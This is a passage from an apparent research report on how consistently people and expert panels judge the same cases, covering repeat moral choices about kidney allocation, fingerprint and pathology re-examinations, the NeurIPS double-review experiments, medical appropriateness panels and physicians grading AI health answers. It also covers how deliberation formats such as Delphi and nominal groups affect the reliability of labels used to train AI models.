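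Checking whether a change of verdict lasts may also work less well for slow judgments. Someone who spends an hour on a kidney case might think of the younger patient's children in March, forget them in April and think of them again in May. She would have a reason each time her verdict changed, even though no change lasted. To tell this from mere wavering, researchers would have to show her the reasons she wrote down in earlier sessions and ask whether she still accepts them.

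The kidney choices show how hard it is, without such records, to tell why people's verdicts changed. Over the sessions, the people with the most stable choices came to rely more on the fact they considered most important. Keswani and colleagues suggest that these people may have grown tired and taken a shortcut, or may have worked out what they cared about through practice. A developer would want to ignore the effects of fatigue and train the model on the settled view, but the choices are consistent with either explanation. If the change was reasoned, which verdict the model should learn depends on the training target.

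### Prediction error for less stable people

Keswani and colleagues also examined how unstable choices affect models trained on them. They split participants at the median by how consistently each person answered the repeated pairs, and again by how well the models fitted to that person's separate sessions agreed. Of the participants, 147 were in the stable half on both measures and 153 were in the unstable half on both.

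They then trained small neural networks on each person's choices and tested them on choices held back from training. In one design, the error rate was 16 percentage points higher for people who were unstable on both measures than for those who were stable on both. The gap was only 5 points for a version of the language model GPT-2 trained on everyone's choices together, but that model had a higher error rate than the individual networks for every group.

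The researchers trained a model on one session and tested it on the later ones. For the least stable people, the model's error also rose with the number of choices made since training. This rise was statistically significant after training on the first, third or fourth session, but fell just short of significance after training on the second.

This growth looks like changing preferences, but it was smaller than the initial gap between the least and most stable people. Models trained on the first session had an estimated error on the very next choices of about 24% for the least stable people and 14% for the most stable. If changing preferences were the main problem, a newly trained model should have done nearly as well on both groups. Random variation in the answers probably explains much of the early gap, but the least stable people also weighed more facts about each patient, and a model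 needs more examples to learn a complicated way of choosing.

### Longer thinking and less stable answers

Boerstler and colleagues found no sign that hasty answers were less stable. In their second study, people kept to their usual choice 93.1% of the time overall and 92.1% of the time for answers that took nine seconds or more. On each of the three divisive pairs, answers that went against a person's usual choice took longer, with a median of eight seconds against six.

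Keswani and colleagues found the same tendency in their larger sample. They put each person's response times on a scale from 0 (fastest) to 1 (slowest), and estimated that stability was about 8 percentage points lower at the slow end than at the fast end, with a margin of error running from about 2 to 14 points.

One explanation is that hard cases both take longer and produce less stable answers. If so, a project that collects slow verdicts could give people an extra half hour without making their labels less repeatable, and the extra time may help. The other explanation is that thinking longer adds variation, because it gives people more chances to notice different things on different days. The extra half hour could then make each label less repeatable.

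Keswani and colleagues' result controls for how hard each pair was, which seems to favour the second reading. But they estimated difficulty with a formula that adds up weighted facts. Someone may find a case difficult for reasons the formula misses, such as a feeling that a long wait matters only if the patient will live long enough to benefit from the kidney. This extra difficulty would still make people slower and less consistent, and the analysis would attribute its effect to response time.

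Comparing answers to the same pair, as Boerstler and colleagues did, has a similar weakness. The patients are the same, but the answers come from different people, and those who found the pair hard would give more of both the slow and the unstable answers. But among Keswani and colleagues' participants with unstable answers, those whose weights also shifted between sessions answered faster than those whose weights held steady. Some people's answers may be unstable because they gave the cases too little thought.

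*The Devil Is in the Deliberation* (Nordgren and Dijksterhuis, 2009) reports five experiments that controlled who deliberated about their preferences. People who deliberated evaluated things less consistently than people who did not. A further experiment traced the difference to harm from deliberating rather than a benefit of not deliberating. According to a summary by Kellogg Insight (2010), deliberation made no difference when there was little information to consider, but with complex information, people who deliberated weighted the same facts differently from one time to the next.

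Difficulty probably explains most of the pattern in the kidney studies, since close calls were unstable in both and response time had a modest effect. The experiments are still a good reason not to assume that more thinking makes verdicts more repeatable. A patient's file or a disputed political claim is the kind of complex information that caused trouble in them. However, the experiments concerned personal preferences rather than moral verdicts, and they do not show what happens when people deliberate for hours or write down their reasoning. A researcher could test this by randomly assigning people to spend two minutes or an hour on each kidney case, then repeating the cases a month or two later.

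### Whether surveys understate stability

Most of this evidence comes from online participants who thought for seconds or minutes. In Boerstler and colleagues' second study, the median answer took six seconds. Keswani and colleagues' sessions lasted about 22 minutes for 60 choices, or about 22 seconds each. By the 30-second limit that Evans and colleagues set, these are fast judgments on a grave subject. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong paid participants one dollar for each session of six dilemmas, which is unlikely to have encouraged prolonged reflection.

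One could object that this instability is measurement error. People might have steady moral views in real life but answer surveys carelessly because no one's life depends on their answers. Bauman and colleagues have argued that participants often don't take such tasks seriously enough to engage with them as they would in reality.

Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong concede that this could be true but argue that it would be a problem for research that uses these surveys to study real moral judgment. How much error is acceptable also depends on the use. Psychologists often treat a repeat correlation of 0.70 as adequate, and the margin of error around 0.66 includes 0.70. But some researchers use a single dilemma to decide whether someone leans utilitarian, and about one participant in seven would be classified differently a week later, which Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong consider too many.

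The kidney studies also limit how much of the instability we can blame on carelessness. Random clicking would make choices inconsistent on easy and hard pairs alike, yet participants in Boerstler and colleagues' second study repeated their choices on the easy pairs at least 99% of the time. After every choice, a window showed them which patient was about to get the kidney and let them go back. They did so on fewer than 2% of the repeated pairs, so misclicks explain very little of the instability. These studies don't rule out that people would think harder about difficult cases if the patients were real.

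For a developer, the objection affects how to fix inconsistent answers more than how much harm they do. A model learns from the recorded answers, so a careless answer does the same damage in training as a real change of mind. Better incentives and more engaging cases could reduce carelessness, but they would not make someone who is truly torn more consistent.

### Experts judging the same material again

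Professionals who repeat their own work are a better guide to considered verdicts, because they have training and familiar tools. Fingerprint examiners compare a mark from a crime scene with a print from a known person and decide whether the two match, don't match, or can't be matched or ruled out with confidence. In *Repeatability and Reproducibility of Decisions by Latent Fingerprint Examiners* (2012), Ulery, Hicklin and colleagues had 72 examiners each repeat 25 comparisons they had made about seven months earlier, without telling them that these were repeats.

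The examiners repeated 89% of their matches and 91% of their correct exclusions. They were again less consistent on difficult comparisons, repeating 92% of the matches they had rated easy or moderate but only 69% of those rated difficult. They seldom switched between a match and an exclusion. Most changes were to or from an inconclusive verdict, so the doubt was usually about whether they had enough evidence to decide.

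The time between judgments made surprisingly little difference when examiners decided whether a mark was good enough to identify someone. They repeated 92% of their decisions after a few days and 90% after seven months. Slow changes in skill or standards can't explain inconsistency that appears within days, so occasion noise is the more likely cause.

The researchers knew where each print came from, so they could also check whether examiners repeated their mistakes. When examiners who had wrongly excluded a true match saw the same prints again, they repeated the mistake only 30% of the time. Most of these errors were therefore probably not the verdict the examiner would give most often. A second session would have flagged about 70% of them but missed those an examiner made consistently.

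Pathologists show an even sharper contrast between clear and borderline cases. In *Diagnostic Reproducibility* (2017), pathologists from eight US states read one glass slide from each of 60 breast specimens twice, at least nine months apart. They repeated their own diagnosis for 92% of invasive cancers, 84% of early cancers confined to the milk ducts, and 53% of cases of atypia (abnormal cells that are not cancer), according to *Photon Absorption Remote Sensing Imaging of Breast Needle Core Biopsies*, which quotes the results.

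An expert's numerical estimates of the same task can vary widely even when the expert has time to work on them. For *Inconsistency of Expert Judgment-based Estimates of Software Development Effort*, Grimstad and Jørgensen paid seven experienced software consultants to estimate how many hours programming tasks would take. Each half-day session covered 20 tasks, or roughly 12 minutes per task. Each consultant estimated six of the tasks twice, at least a month apart. The higher estimate exceeded the lower by 71% on average, and one consultant estimated 80 hours for a task the first time and 30 the second. The correlation between the two sets of estimates was still 0.7, which would conventionally be considered adequate.

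Adding up each person's estimates for the six tasks reduced the typical inconsistency from 50% to 36%, because some of the errors cancelled out. But consistent estimates were not always accurate. The person with the lowest median inconsistency had missed the true time by a median of 81% in an earlier experiment, in which the consultants also carried out the tasks. With only seven people, we can't say how common it is to be consistent but inaccurate.

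Medical panels that follow the RAND/UCLA method appear far more stable. In Herman, Whitley and colleagues (2019), *The impact of patient preferences and costs*, panellists rated spinal manipulation and a related treatment for many kinds of back and neck patient, then rated them again almost three years later with their earlier ratings in front of them. The researchers asked them to make changes in response to new evidence, and most changed nothing before the second meeting. The two sets of ratings correlated at 0.97. The study measures how often experts see a reason to revise a verdict they can read, but it doesn't show what they would have said without the reminder.

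Another panel rated 1,126 kinds of heart patient in two rounds. *Panellist Consistency in the Assessment of Medical Appropriateness* (McDonnell, Meijler and colleagues, 1996) found that individual members were slightly inconsistent, while the panel as a whole was very consistent. Consistency here meant that the ratings fitted together logically, so this too was not a blind repeat.

Experts can also rate faster than the procedure suggests. Herman and colleagues' panellists read a detailed review of the evidence, but their first round of ratings took only two to three hours. The back pain panel had 900 kinds of patient to rate, which leaves about ten seconds for each. The software estimates, which took 12 minutes each, are much closer to deliberated judgments. Nobody seems to have published a blind repeat of moral verdicts that each took an hour or more, so a project collecting such verdicts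 will have to measure its own repeat rate.

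## How often different people and panels reach the same verdict

Expert committees often reach opposite decisions about the same work, even when they have months to judge it. The largest test took place at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference that accepts about a quarter of submitted papers. In 2021 its organisers chose about 10% of submissions at random and had two separate committees review each one.

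Each committee had its own reviewers, usually three or more, who wrote reviews, read the authors' replies and discussed the paper. An area chair then recommended a decision, and a senior area chair helped keep decisions consistent across papers. Neither committee knew about the other. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) reports the results for 882 papers. Cortes and Lawrence ran a smaller version when they organised the 2014 conference, and describe it in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021).

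| | 2014 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers reviewed twice | 166 | 882 |
| Both committees accepted | 22 | 99 |
| Both rejected, or the authors withdrew | 101 | 580 |
| Opposite decisions | 43 (25.9%) | 203 (23.0%) |
| Opposite decisions expected by chance | 37.5% | 35.1% |
| Accepted papers that the other committee rejected | 49% | 51% |

If the 2021 conference had run its review again with different people, about half of the accepted papers would have changed. The committees agreed on 77% of papers, but mostly on which ones to reject. Two committees that accepted papers at random, at the same rate, would have agreed on 65%. Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is about 0.34 for 2021 and 0.31 for 2014.

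The 23% figure may be slightly too low. Authors withdrew 118 of the 882 papers after seeing their first reviews, and the analysis counts these as agreement. Without them, the committees disagreed on 203 of 764 papers, or 27%. But authors tended to withdraw papers with bad reviews, most of which both committees would probably have rejected.

The committees also didn't always see the same evidence. Some authors put more effort into answering the committee that seemed more favourable, and for 50 papers they replied only to the committee that had given higher scores. The conference accepted only two of those 50, so these one-sided replies can explain very few of the 203 opposite decisions.

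Submissions had grown more than fivefold since 2014, and many researchers complained that reviewing had become more random. The two experiments show no sign of an increase in randomness, although the 2014 estimate is rough because it is based on only 166 papers.

### How many of the disagreements were close calls

One defence of the committees is that many of these papers could have gone either way. Area chairs could mark a decision as one that might move up or down. Beygelzimer and colleagues recounted the results, treating an acceptance and a rejection as consistent if either committee's chair had marked the decision as movable towards the other. This reduced opposite decisions from 23% of papers to 16%, or from 203 papers to about 141.

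The organisers later showed area chairs and senior area chairs the other committee's reviews and asked them to explain the different decisions. In 48% of the responses, the chair called the paper borderline and saw no real disagreement. In 45% they stood by their own committee's decision, and in 7% they thought the other committee was right. The survey suggests more close calls than the original marks do, but the responses covered only 99 of the 203 papers. A paper may also look more borderline to a chair who knows that the other committee disagreed. There were also 24 papers on which each committee was unanimous but the two reached opposite decisions.

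The defence is fair to the committees, but it doesn't help much with training a model on their decisions, because a paper that barely got in has the same "accept" label as an outstanding one. Keeping the chairs' marks with the labels would help, but those marks would have flagged less than a third of the conflicts.

A stricter or looser threshold would not have solved the problem either. One committee chose 29 papers for special presentations and the other chose 25, but only three papers were on both lists. If the conference had also accepted every paper that chairs marked as a near miss, it would have accepted about a third of papers, and a rerun would still have changed the decision on 43% of those.

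### How much of a reviewer's score is personal

Cortes and Lawrence used about 6,000 scores from the 2014 conference to estimate where reviewers' differences came from. They split each score into three parts:

score = quality that reviewers agree on + reviewer's general leniency + remainder

The variance in scores was 1.28 from differences between papers, 0.24 from differences in reviewers' leniency, and 1.27 from individual reviewers' views of individual papers. After correcting for leniency, about half of the variation was particular to one reviewer's view of one paper. Cortes and Lawrence call this half subjective, but it also includes mistakes, such as missing an error in a proof, and occasion noise, which can't be separated out because no reviewer scored the same paper twice.

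Even this estimate may be too high. If half of the variation is shared, the Spearman–Brown formula implies that the average scores of two independent groups of three reviewers should correlate at about 0.75, but the actual correlation between committees was 0.55. One possible explanation is that reviewers on the same committee influenced each other, which would make their scores more alike than those of independent reviewers. In 2021 the committees' average scores correlated at 0.575 before authors replied and reviewers discussed the papers, which implies a reliability of only about 0.3 for a single reviewer. Afterward the correlation was 0.586, so the replies and discussion did almost nothing to increase agreement between the committees.

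More consistent committees would not necessarily make better decisions. Cortes and Lawrence point out that two committees could agree perfectly by accepting the papers with the most references. As a rough check on validity, they counted the citations the 2014 papers had received seven years later. Among accepted papers, review scores had no significant correlation with citations. Among rejected papers that later appeared elsewhere, those with higher scores tended to have more citations. Citations are a flawed measure of quality, but these results suggest that reviewers are much better at recognising weak papers than at ranking good ones.

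### Medical panels rating the same patients

Medical panels that follow the RAND/UCLA method usually agree more often than the NeurIPS committees did. Shekelle, Kahan and colleagues (1998), in *The Reproducibility of a Method to Identify the Overuse and Underuse*, formed three panels of nine experts for coronary revascularisation, which restores blood flow to the heart, and three more for hysterectomy, the removal of the womb. They drew the members at random from lists of nominated experts and balanced the specialties, so the panels differed in little except their individual members.

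All three panels rated the same scenarios from 1 to 9. The researchers used the ratings to decide when a procedure was inappropriate, meaning that performing it would be overuse, and when it was necessary, meaning that withholding it would be underuse.

| Verdict | Agreement between panels | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Revascularisation is inappropriate | 94% to 96% | 0.52 |
| Revascularisation is necessary | 92% to 93% | 0.83 |
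| Hysterectomy is inappropriate | 70% to 88% | 0.51 |

The panels agreed slightly more often about inappropriate revascularisation than about necessary revascularisation, yet kappa was much lower because they rarely judged the procedure inappropriate. The published figures imply that panels would have agreed by chance on about 90% of scenarios when judging inappropriateness, but only about 55% when judging necessity. Kappa was near 0.5 for both inappropriate revascularisation and hysterectomy, even though panels disagreed more often about hysterectomy, on more than a quarter of scenarios in two of the three comparisons between panels.

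Shekelle and colleagues then applied each panel's criteria to the records of real patients who had undergone the procedures. The share classed as treated inappropriately varied by 100% between panels, which presumably means it was twice as high under one panel's criteria as under another's. The share classed as needing the procedure varied by only 20%. A hospital investigated for unnecessary surgery could therefore appear to perform twice as much of it under one panel's criteria as under another's, although all the panels were drawn from the same pool of experts and used the same method.

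The researchers concluded that such criteria may be useful for comparing groups of patients but should not determine an individual's care on their own. The same applies to a model trained on one panel's verdicts. If the panel is strict, its strictness affects every hospital in a comparison, so the ranking may still be informative. But when the model classifies one patient's operation as inappropriate, there is no comparison to offset that strictness.

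Panels can disagree in ways that don't show up in the cases people actually encounter. In *Reproducibility of measures of overuse of cataract surgery by three physician panels* (1999), three panels rated 2,894 scenarios. One consisted entirely of eye specialists. The other two mixed specialties, with one meeting in person and the other working by post. Agreement across the scenarios was moderate, with a weighted kappa of 0.53 (a measure that counts near misses as partial agreement). The eye specialists called surgery inappropriate in 0.4% of scenarios, compared with 6.6% for the mixed panel that met in person.

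The researchers then matched 1,020 real operations to the scenarios. The eye specialists and the mixed panel now looked almost identical, each classing 92% of the operations as appropriate. However, the patients' records matched only 259 of the scenarios, and few of the operations were ones that either panel objected to. The two panels might agree less about less typical patients, which the 92% figures alone would not show. The panel working by post classed only 70% of the operations as appropriate, but the way it worked may account for some of that gap.

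### Agreement among experts who label data for AI

AI developers now collect expert verdicts on a large scale to train and grade models, and many of these verdicts concern health. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analyses 60,896 judgments from 186 physicians about whether AI answers to health questions met particular criteria. *ClinConsensus* (2026) compares two separate groups of Chinese physicians, 135 in total, who graded the same 2,750 answers, each against 30 criteria. In *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (2026), ten physicians judged whether answers were correct. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026), three psychiatrists rated 360 AI answers to people describing mental health problems.

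Other projects ask people which of two pieces of work is better. In *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), professionals from 44 occupations compared documents, spreadsheets and other work from their own occupations, some made by people and some by AI. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) reports how often experts preferred the same AI-written research report. *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* (Casu, Battiato and Cavallaro, 2026) and *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) study people's comparisons of answers from AI models.

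| Source | Question | Agreement | Corrected for chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* | Is the clinical answer correct? | 84% | 0.61 |
| *ClinConsensus* | Does the health answer meet this criterion? | 77% | about 0.54 |
| Borgohain and Mariathas | Does the health answer meet this criterion? | 78% | about 0.4 |
| *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* | Which research report is better? | 71% | 0.43 |
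| Patwardhan and colleagues | Which work product is better? | 71% | at most 0.42 |
| Casu and colleagues | Which AI answer is better? | not given | 0.47 |
| Zhang and colleagues | Which AI answer is better? | not given | 0.27 and 0.39 (two datasets) |
| Jafari and colleagues | How good or safe is the answer, from 1 to 5? | not given | 0.09 to 0.30 |

The values marked "about" or "at most" follow from the published rates. The last column mixes kappa, Krippendorff's alpha and intraclass correlations, so small differences between rows mean little. The 77% for *ClinConsensus* is the average of agreement on "met" and agreement on "not met". This average is close to ordinary agreement because physicians gave the two verdicts about equally often.

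The 71% agreement in *GDPval* is less impressive than it looks. Graders could call a tie, and a tie against a clear preference counts as half an agreement, so two people who guessed would score at least 50%. Agreement was highest for the weaker models, whose work was easier to tell apart from a professional's. The strongest models in the study date from 2025, so professionals might well agree less about the work of today's much better models.

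Time per judgment varies widely among the projects that report it. The comparisons in *GDPval* took more than an hour each on average. In *When Can We Trust LLMs in Mental Health?* (2025), reviewers rated seven qualities and spent five to ten minutes on a conversation with ten AI responses, or 30 to 60 seconds per response. The *GDPval* professionals agreed no more often than the experts who compared research reports, so an hour of expert attention doesn't guarantee agreement. The extra time may still have helped, because the *GDPval* tasks may have been harder.

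Some published agreement figures exclude annotators who disagreed with the rest. Casu and colleagues recruited six annotators and dropped one who agreed with the others less than they agreed among themselves, so the alpha of 0.47 covers only the remaining five. Those five also disagreed less sharply than the alpha suggests, because in 63% of their disagreements one person called a tie while another chose a side. When both chose a side, the average kappa was 0.68. A project that doesn't allow ties may therefore record a sharp conflict between two people who both find the answers nearly equal.

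Differences in how leniently physicians grade account for little of the disagreement in HealthBench. Borgohain and Mariathas attribute 2.4% of the variation in grades to physicians' general leniency and 15.8% to the criterion. The remaining 81.8%, which they describe as pattern noise plus occasion noise, must also include real differences in quality between answers, because their model has no separate term for the answer being graded.

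The variance in grades can be roughly split by source. Two physicians grading the same case disagree about 22% of the time. Half of that, 0.11, is the variance from changing the physician, or about 61% of the total variance of 0.18. Differences in leniency account for 2.4% of the total, which leaves about 58% for pattern and occasion noise together. About 23% of the total reflects differences between answers that both physicians recognise. No physician graded the same case twice, so the stable share of the 58% is unknown.

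### Telling error from a real difference of opinion

Suppose two members of a hospital committee disagree about which of two patients should get a kidney. One of them may have misread the file, which checking it would fix. They may understand "benefit" differently, with one counting extra years of life and the other quality of life, which clearer instructions would fix. Or they may disagree about how much a long wait should matter, which neither remedy would resolve.

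*From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) defines an annotation error as a label given for an invalid reason, such as carelessness, misunderstood instructions or a technical fault. Researchers need evidence beyond the label itself to determine the reason.

Agreement varies with what people are asked to judge. In *MKA* (2026), professionals checked whether AI work met factual requirements, such as a calculated value falling within a set tolerance, and pairs of them agreed 99.8% of the time. Finance experts in *FrontierFinance* (2026) also gave very similar scores. They disagreed about whether a financial model was easy to verify and maintain, but rarely about whether the numbers were right. The ten German physicians agreed fairly well on whether answers were correct, but their alpha was only 0.21 when they rated how difficult the questions were. Experts comparing research reports agreed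 more on law and science than on art and daily life.

This pattern suggests that careless mistakes are not the main problem, because careless people would also disagree about simple facts. But people can also disagree widely about hard factual questions, such as whether a diagnosis is accurate. In *Beyond Acuity Accuracy* (2026), two clinicians rated conversations in which an AI system assessed how urgently patients needed care. On a six-point scale, they gave the same score for the accuracy of the diagnosis in only 25% of cases, compared with 90% for the use of medical jargon. Their diagnosis scores were within one point of each other in 78% of cases, so some of the disagreement may come from how each clinician used the scale.

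Asking people for their reasons gives more direct evidence. In *VariErr NLI* (2024), the source of the annotations that Chew and colleagues analysed, annotators explained each label they gave to 500 pairs of sentences, then later judged whether their own and each other's explanations were valid. If someone rejects their own earlier explanation, the label was probably a mistake. If they still accept it, and others who chose a different label accept it too, the sentences probably have more than one reasonable reading. An explanation that only its author accepts is harder to classify, because the author may be wrong or may see something the others miss.

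In the NeurIPS survey, chairs could likewise read the other committee's reasons. In some cases one committee had erred by missing a serious problem that the other found, such as a faulty proof or very similar earlier work. In others, experts saw the same limitations but disagreed about how much they mattered. Chairs conceded in only 7% of responses that the other committee was right, but error may have caused more than 7% of the disagreements because, as Beygelzimer and colleagues note, people find it hard to change an opinion once they have formed it.

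Zhang and colleagues read samples of the pairs that people disagreed about in two large collections of preferences between AI answers, looking for features that might have divided them. A factual error or similar fault in an answer played a part in 14% of disagreements in one collection and 24% in the other. Differences in length played a part in 38% and 44%, and vague requests in about a fifth in each. These are the researchers' guesses about other people's reasons, and their agreement with one another about the causes had a kappa of slightly under 0.6.

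Missing information is another cause of disagreement, and one that developers can address. In HealthBench, physicians split on 28% of cases when the patient's question was ambiguous or left out important context. They split on only 13% when the medical evidence was uncertain, no more than when there was no uncertainty. Physicians may fill the gaps in a vague question with different assumptions, but agree that an answer handles real medical uncertainty well. These categories of uncertainty explain only about 3% of the variation in disagreement, and nobody has yet tested how much of it came from the gaps by supplying the missing facts and asking the physicians to grade again.

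The psychiatrists' ratings show how hard it can be to tell differences in values from differences in how people read a criterion. Before rating anything, the psychiatrists spent 90 minutes going through the scales and discussing practice examples. Agreement was still poor, and it was lowest on whether an answer made the limits of an AI system clear. One psychiatrist gave 92% of the answers a 2 out of 5 on this item. When a colleague gave an answer a 4, this psychiatrist gave it a 2 in 96% of cases, a gap too regular to come from carelessness.

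In interviews, the stricter psychiatrist said an answer had to remind users explicitly that they were talking to an AI and not a professional. The more lenient one was satisfied if the answer didn't claim to be therapy and suggested professional help. Jafari and colleagues see this as a conflict of values that better measurement could not resolve. That may be true of the psychiatrists' disagreement over what AI systems should do, but their scores might be easier to reconcile. If the instructions stated whether an explicit reminder was required, they could give the same score and still disagree about whether it should be.

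Krippendorff's alpha for this item was −0.20, which Jafari and colleagues interpret as disagreement worse than chance, with some raters scoring low when others scored high. But alpha can also be negative when nobody's scores move in the opposite direction to anyone else's. If each person keeps to their own part of the scale, two scores for the same answer will on average be further apart than two picked at random from the whole dataset, because the random two sometimes come from the same person.

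The interviews give better evidence of differing values on other items. One psychiatrist first asked of any answer, "could this hurt someone?", while another worried that a safe but cold answer would make a person close the chat and never try again. The three also disagreed more about answers that might encourage suicidal thoughts than about answers on attention disorders, as they might if they accepted different levels of risk. With only three psychiatrists, we can't tell how common each outlook is. People can also invent a principle afterwards to explain ratings they gave for other reasons.

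A second session would help check this. If each psychiatrist kept to the same pattern, the differences would be stable, though a rater can misunderstand the same instruction twice. Researchers could therefore correct misread facts, clarify the disputed criterion and show each rater the others' reasons before asking for a final verdict, while keeping the original independent verdicts.

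## What changes when people deliberate in a different way

Showing raters each other's reasons changes the deliberation format, which may change both their verdicts and how reliable those verdicts are. Someone collecting verdicts has five main options.

In private reflection, each person studies the case alone and gives a verdict. In the Delphi method, members rate the cases by post or online, receive a summary of the whole group's ratings, and rate again without ever talking to each other. A nominal group, much like the RAND/UCLA panels, meets between two rounds of private rating. *Consensus development methods, and their use in clinical guideline development* (Murphy, Black and colleagues, 1998) lists Delphi and the nominal group among the three main formal methods in health care. A jury talks until it reaches a joint verdict. In adjudication, several people judge independently, then either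 a senior reviewer settles their disagreements or they settle them by discussion.

The costs below are invented for one kidney case with five raters. They assume 30 minutes to study the file, 10 minutes to reconsider after written feedback, and 20 minutes of discussion, with a facilitator for the nominal group. They also assume that the raters disagree on a quarter of cases and that the senior reviewer spends 30 minutes on each disputed case.

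| Format | What it should correct | Person-minutes per case |
|---|---|---|
| Private reflection | Hasty first impressions | 150 |
| Delphi | Oversights, without pressure from confident speakers | 200 |
| Nominal group | Missed facts and missed arguments | 270 |
| Jury | Disagreement that would leave no single decision | 250 |
| Adjudication | Mistakes by less experienced or less careful raters | about 158 |

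Meetings have further costs. *Conducting Online Expert panels* (2011) lists matching experts' schedules, arranging the meeting and finding a skilled facilitator.

### Private reflection and the order of cases

Thinking longer can change people's verdicts without removing the influences it is supposed to remove. In *Philosophers' biased judgments persist despite training, expertise and reflection*, Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015) gave moral dilemmas to 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects. In one dilemma, someone flips a switch to divert a runaway boxcar from five people towards one. In another, someone saves the five by pushing one person into the boxcar's path or dropping that person into it through a trapdoor.

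The researchers told half of the participants to consider arguments for and against their first reaction and to imagine different ways of describing the case, and made them wait at least 15 seconds before answering. These participants had a median response time of 98 seconds on the first dilemma, twice that of the others, and judged pushing and dropping more harshly. They also gave the two dilemmas the same rating less often (39% compared with 54%).

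The order of the dilemmas mattered as much as before. On a scale from 1 (extremely good) to 7 (extremely bad), people rated flipping the switch 3.2 on average when they saw it first and 4.2 when they saw it second, so the order moved the average verdict from the good side of neutral to the bad side. Neither reflection nor training in philosophy detectably reduced this shift, though the study was large enough that it would very probably have revealed even a small reduction.

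Philosophy professors who specialised in ethics did no better, with 26% rating the two dilemmas the same when the switch dilemma came first and 56% when it came second. Philosophers who said they already had a stable opinion on these dilemmas were no more resistant to the effect of order. These groups were smaller, so the comparisons between them are less certain.

Wording had a large effect too. In another problem, a nuclear accident threatens 600 people, and participants choose between saving 200 for certain and a one-in-three chance of saving everyone. Across this and a similar problem, 79% of philosophers chose the gamble when the options gave the number who would die, but only 32% when they gave the number saved. Reflection did not reduce this gap either. The psychologist David Mandel has proposed that people read "200 will be saved" as "at least 200", which could make some of the gap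 reasonable. Schwitzgebel and Cushman reply that the effect was no smaller among experts on framing effects, who would know that the figures were meant to be exact.

A minute and a half is much less time than an hour with a patient's file, and participants in this study didn't hear anyone else's arguments. The experiment still gives a reason to be careful about written justifications. In *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?* (2012), Schwitzgebel and Cushman found that the order of the cases also influenced which general principles philosophers endorsed afterwards. The 2015 study did not reproduce this for the principle they had expected to shift, the doctrine of double effect, which treats harming someone as a means as worse than harming them as a side effect. If the earlier result is right, the order of the cases may partly shape people's reasons as well as their verdicts.

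Order effects are easy to miss in a study of reliability. Suppose a hospital shows every rater the same shocking case just before a borderline one in both sessions. The shocking case may shift everyone's verdict on the borderline case in the same direction both times, which wouldn't lower agreement between raters or between sessions. Each rater should see the cases in a different random order in each session. Members of a discussion group have to take the cases in the same order, so the order should vary between groups.

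### Written feedback compared with discussion

*A comparison of formal consensus methods used for developing clinical guidelines* (2006) tested whether discussion produces more reliable judgments than written feedback. In England, 213 general practitioners and mental health professionals rated four treatments, including cognitive behavioural therapy and antidepressants, in four Delphi groups and four nominal groups.

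In *An experimental study of the influence of individual participant characteristics* (Carpenter, Hutchings and colleagues, 2007), participants first rated 64 scenarios from 1 to 9 at home. In one, they judged whether cognitive behavioural therapy was a good option for a patient with irritable bowel syndrome who showed signs of depression. Everyone then received their own ratings and the spread of ratings in their group. The Delphi groups rated again by post, while the nominal groups discussed each scenario in turn before rating again in private.

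By the end, members of the nominal groups agreed with one another more closely than members of the Delphi groups did. But the nominal groups' judgments were less reliable, with kappas of 0.41 and 0.65, compared with 0.88 and 0.89 for the Delphi groups. Neither format produced judgments that better matched the research evidence, so the closer consensus brought no visible gain in validity.

Some of the gap in kappa may come from group size rather than discussion. The Delphi groups had about 42 members each and the nominal groups about 11, and the median of 42 ratings is steadier than the median of 11. If we treat kappa as a reliability and apply the Spearman–Brown formula, a value of 0.885 for 42 people implies about 0.15 for one person and 0.67 for 11, which is close to the better of the two nominal results. The calculation is rough, because the formula was designed for averages and correlations,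 but it suggests that group size could explain more than half of the difference.

The participants may also have differed. The researchers recruited for the nominal group meetings and the postal groups through separate invitations, and fewer than one in ten of those invited to either took part. The nominal groups already agreed more closely than the postal groups in the first round, before anyone had spoken, so discussion can't have produced all of their consensus.

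People moved towards their groups between rounds. Across both formats, for every point someone's first rating was above the group's median, their second rating was about 0.3 points lower than it would otherwise have been. Some of this would have happened without feedback, because an unusually high rating tends to be followed by a more ordinary one.

The nominal groups also rated cognitive behavioural therapy and antidepressants more favourably than the Delphi groups did. In the wider research programme, which included 16 groups that met, Carpenter and colleagues estimated that meeting moved ratings 0.15 points further towards treatment than postal feedback did. The shift is small on a nine-point scale, but a model trained on ratings from one format would learn it as part of the right answer.

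Even if group size explains most of the gap in kappa, Delphi has the practical advantage that it can more easily include larger groups. Adding thirty people to a postal round only requires sending thirty more questionnaires, while adding them to a meeting that has to get through 64 scenarios would leave most of them with little chance to speak.

### How agreement can rise while reliability falls

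Members of a group hear the same arguments in the same order. Suppose a five-person committee is deciding which of two patients should get a kidney. If one member says early on that the older patient has missed two appointments, all five will weigh it. In another committee, nobody may mention it. Errors that would have varied from person to person if members had judged alone now vary from group to group, and agreement within a group can't reveal them.

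In the earlier kidney example, differences between cases had a variance of 40, and one person's departures from the general view of a case had a variance of 45. If five people judge alone, their average has an error variance of 9 (45 ÷ 5).

Suppose that five people now discuss each case. Their personal departures shrink from 45 to 15, but the group acquires a shared departure with a variance of 15, which depends on who spoke and what they happened to mention. The reliability of the group's average is then:

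reliability = case ÷ (case + shared + personal ÷ n)

Here n is the number of members. For five people, this gives 40 ÷ (40 + 15 + 3), or 0.69. For two members of the same group, the shared departure counts towards their agreement, so their correlation is (40 + 15) ÷ (40 + 15 + 15), or 0.79.

| Correlation between | Before discussion | After discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Two members of one group | 0.47 | 0.79 |
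| The averages of two groups | 0.82 | 0.69 |

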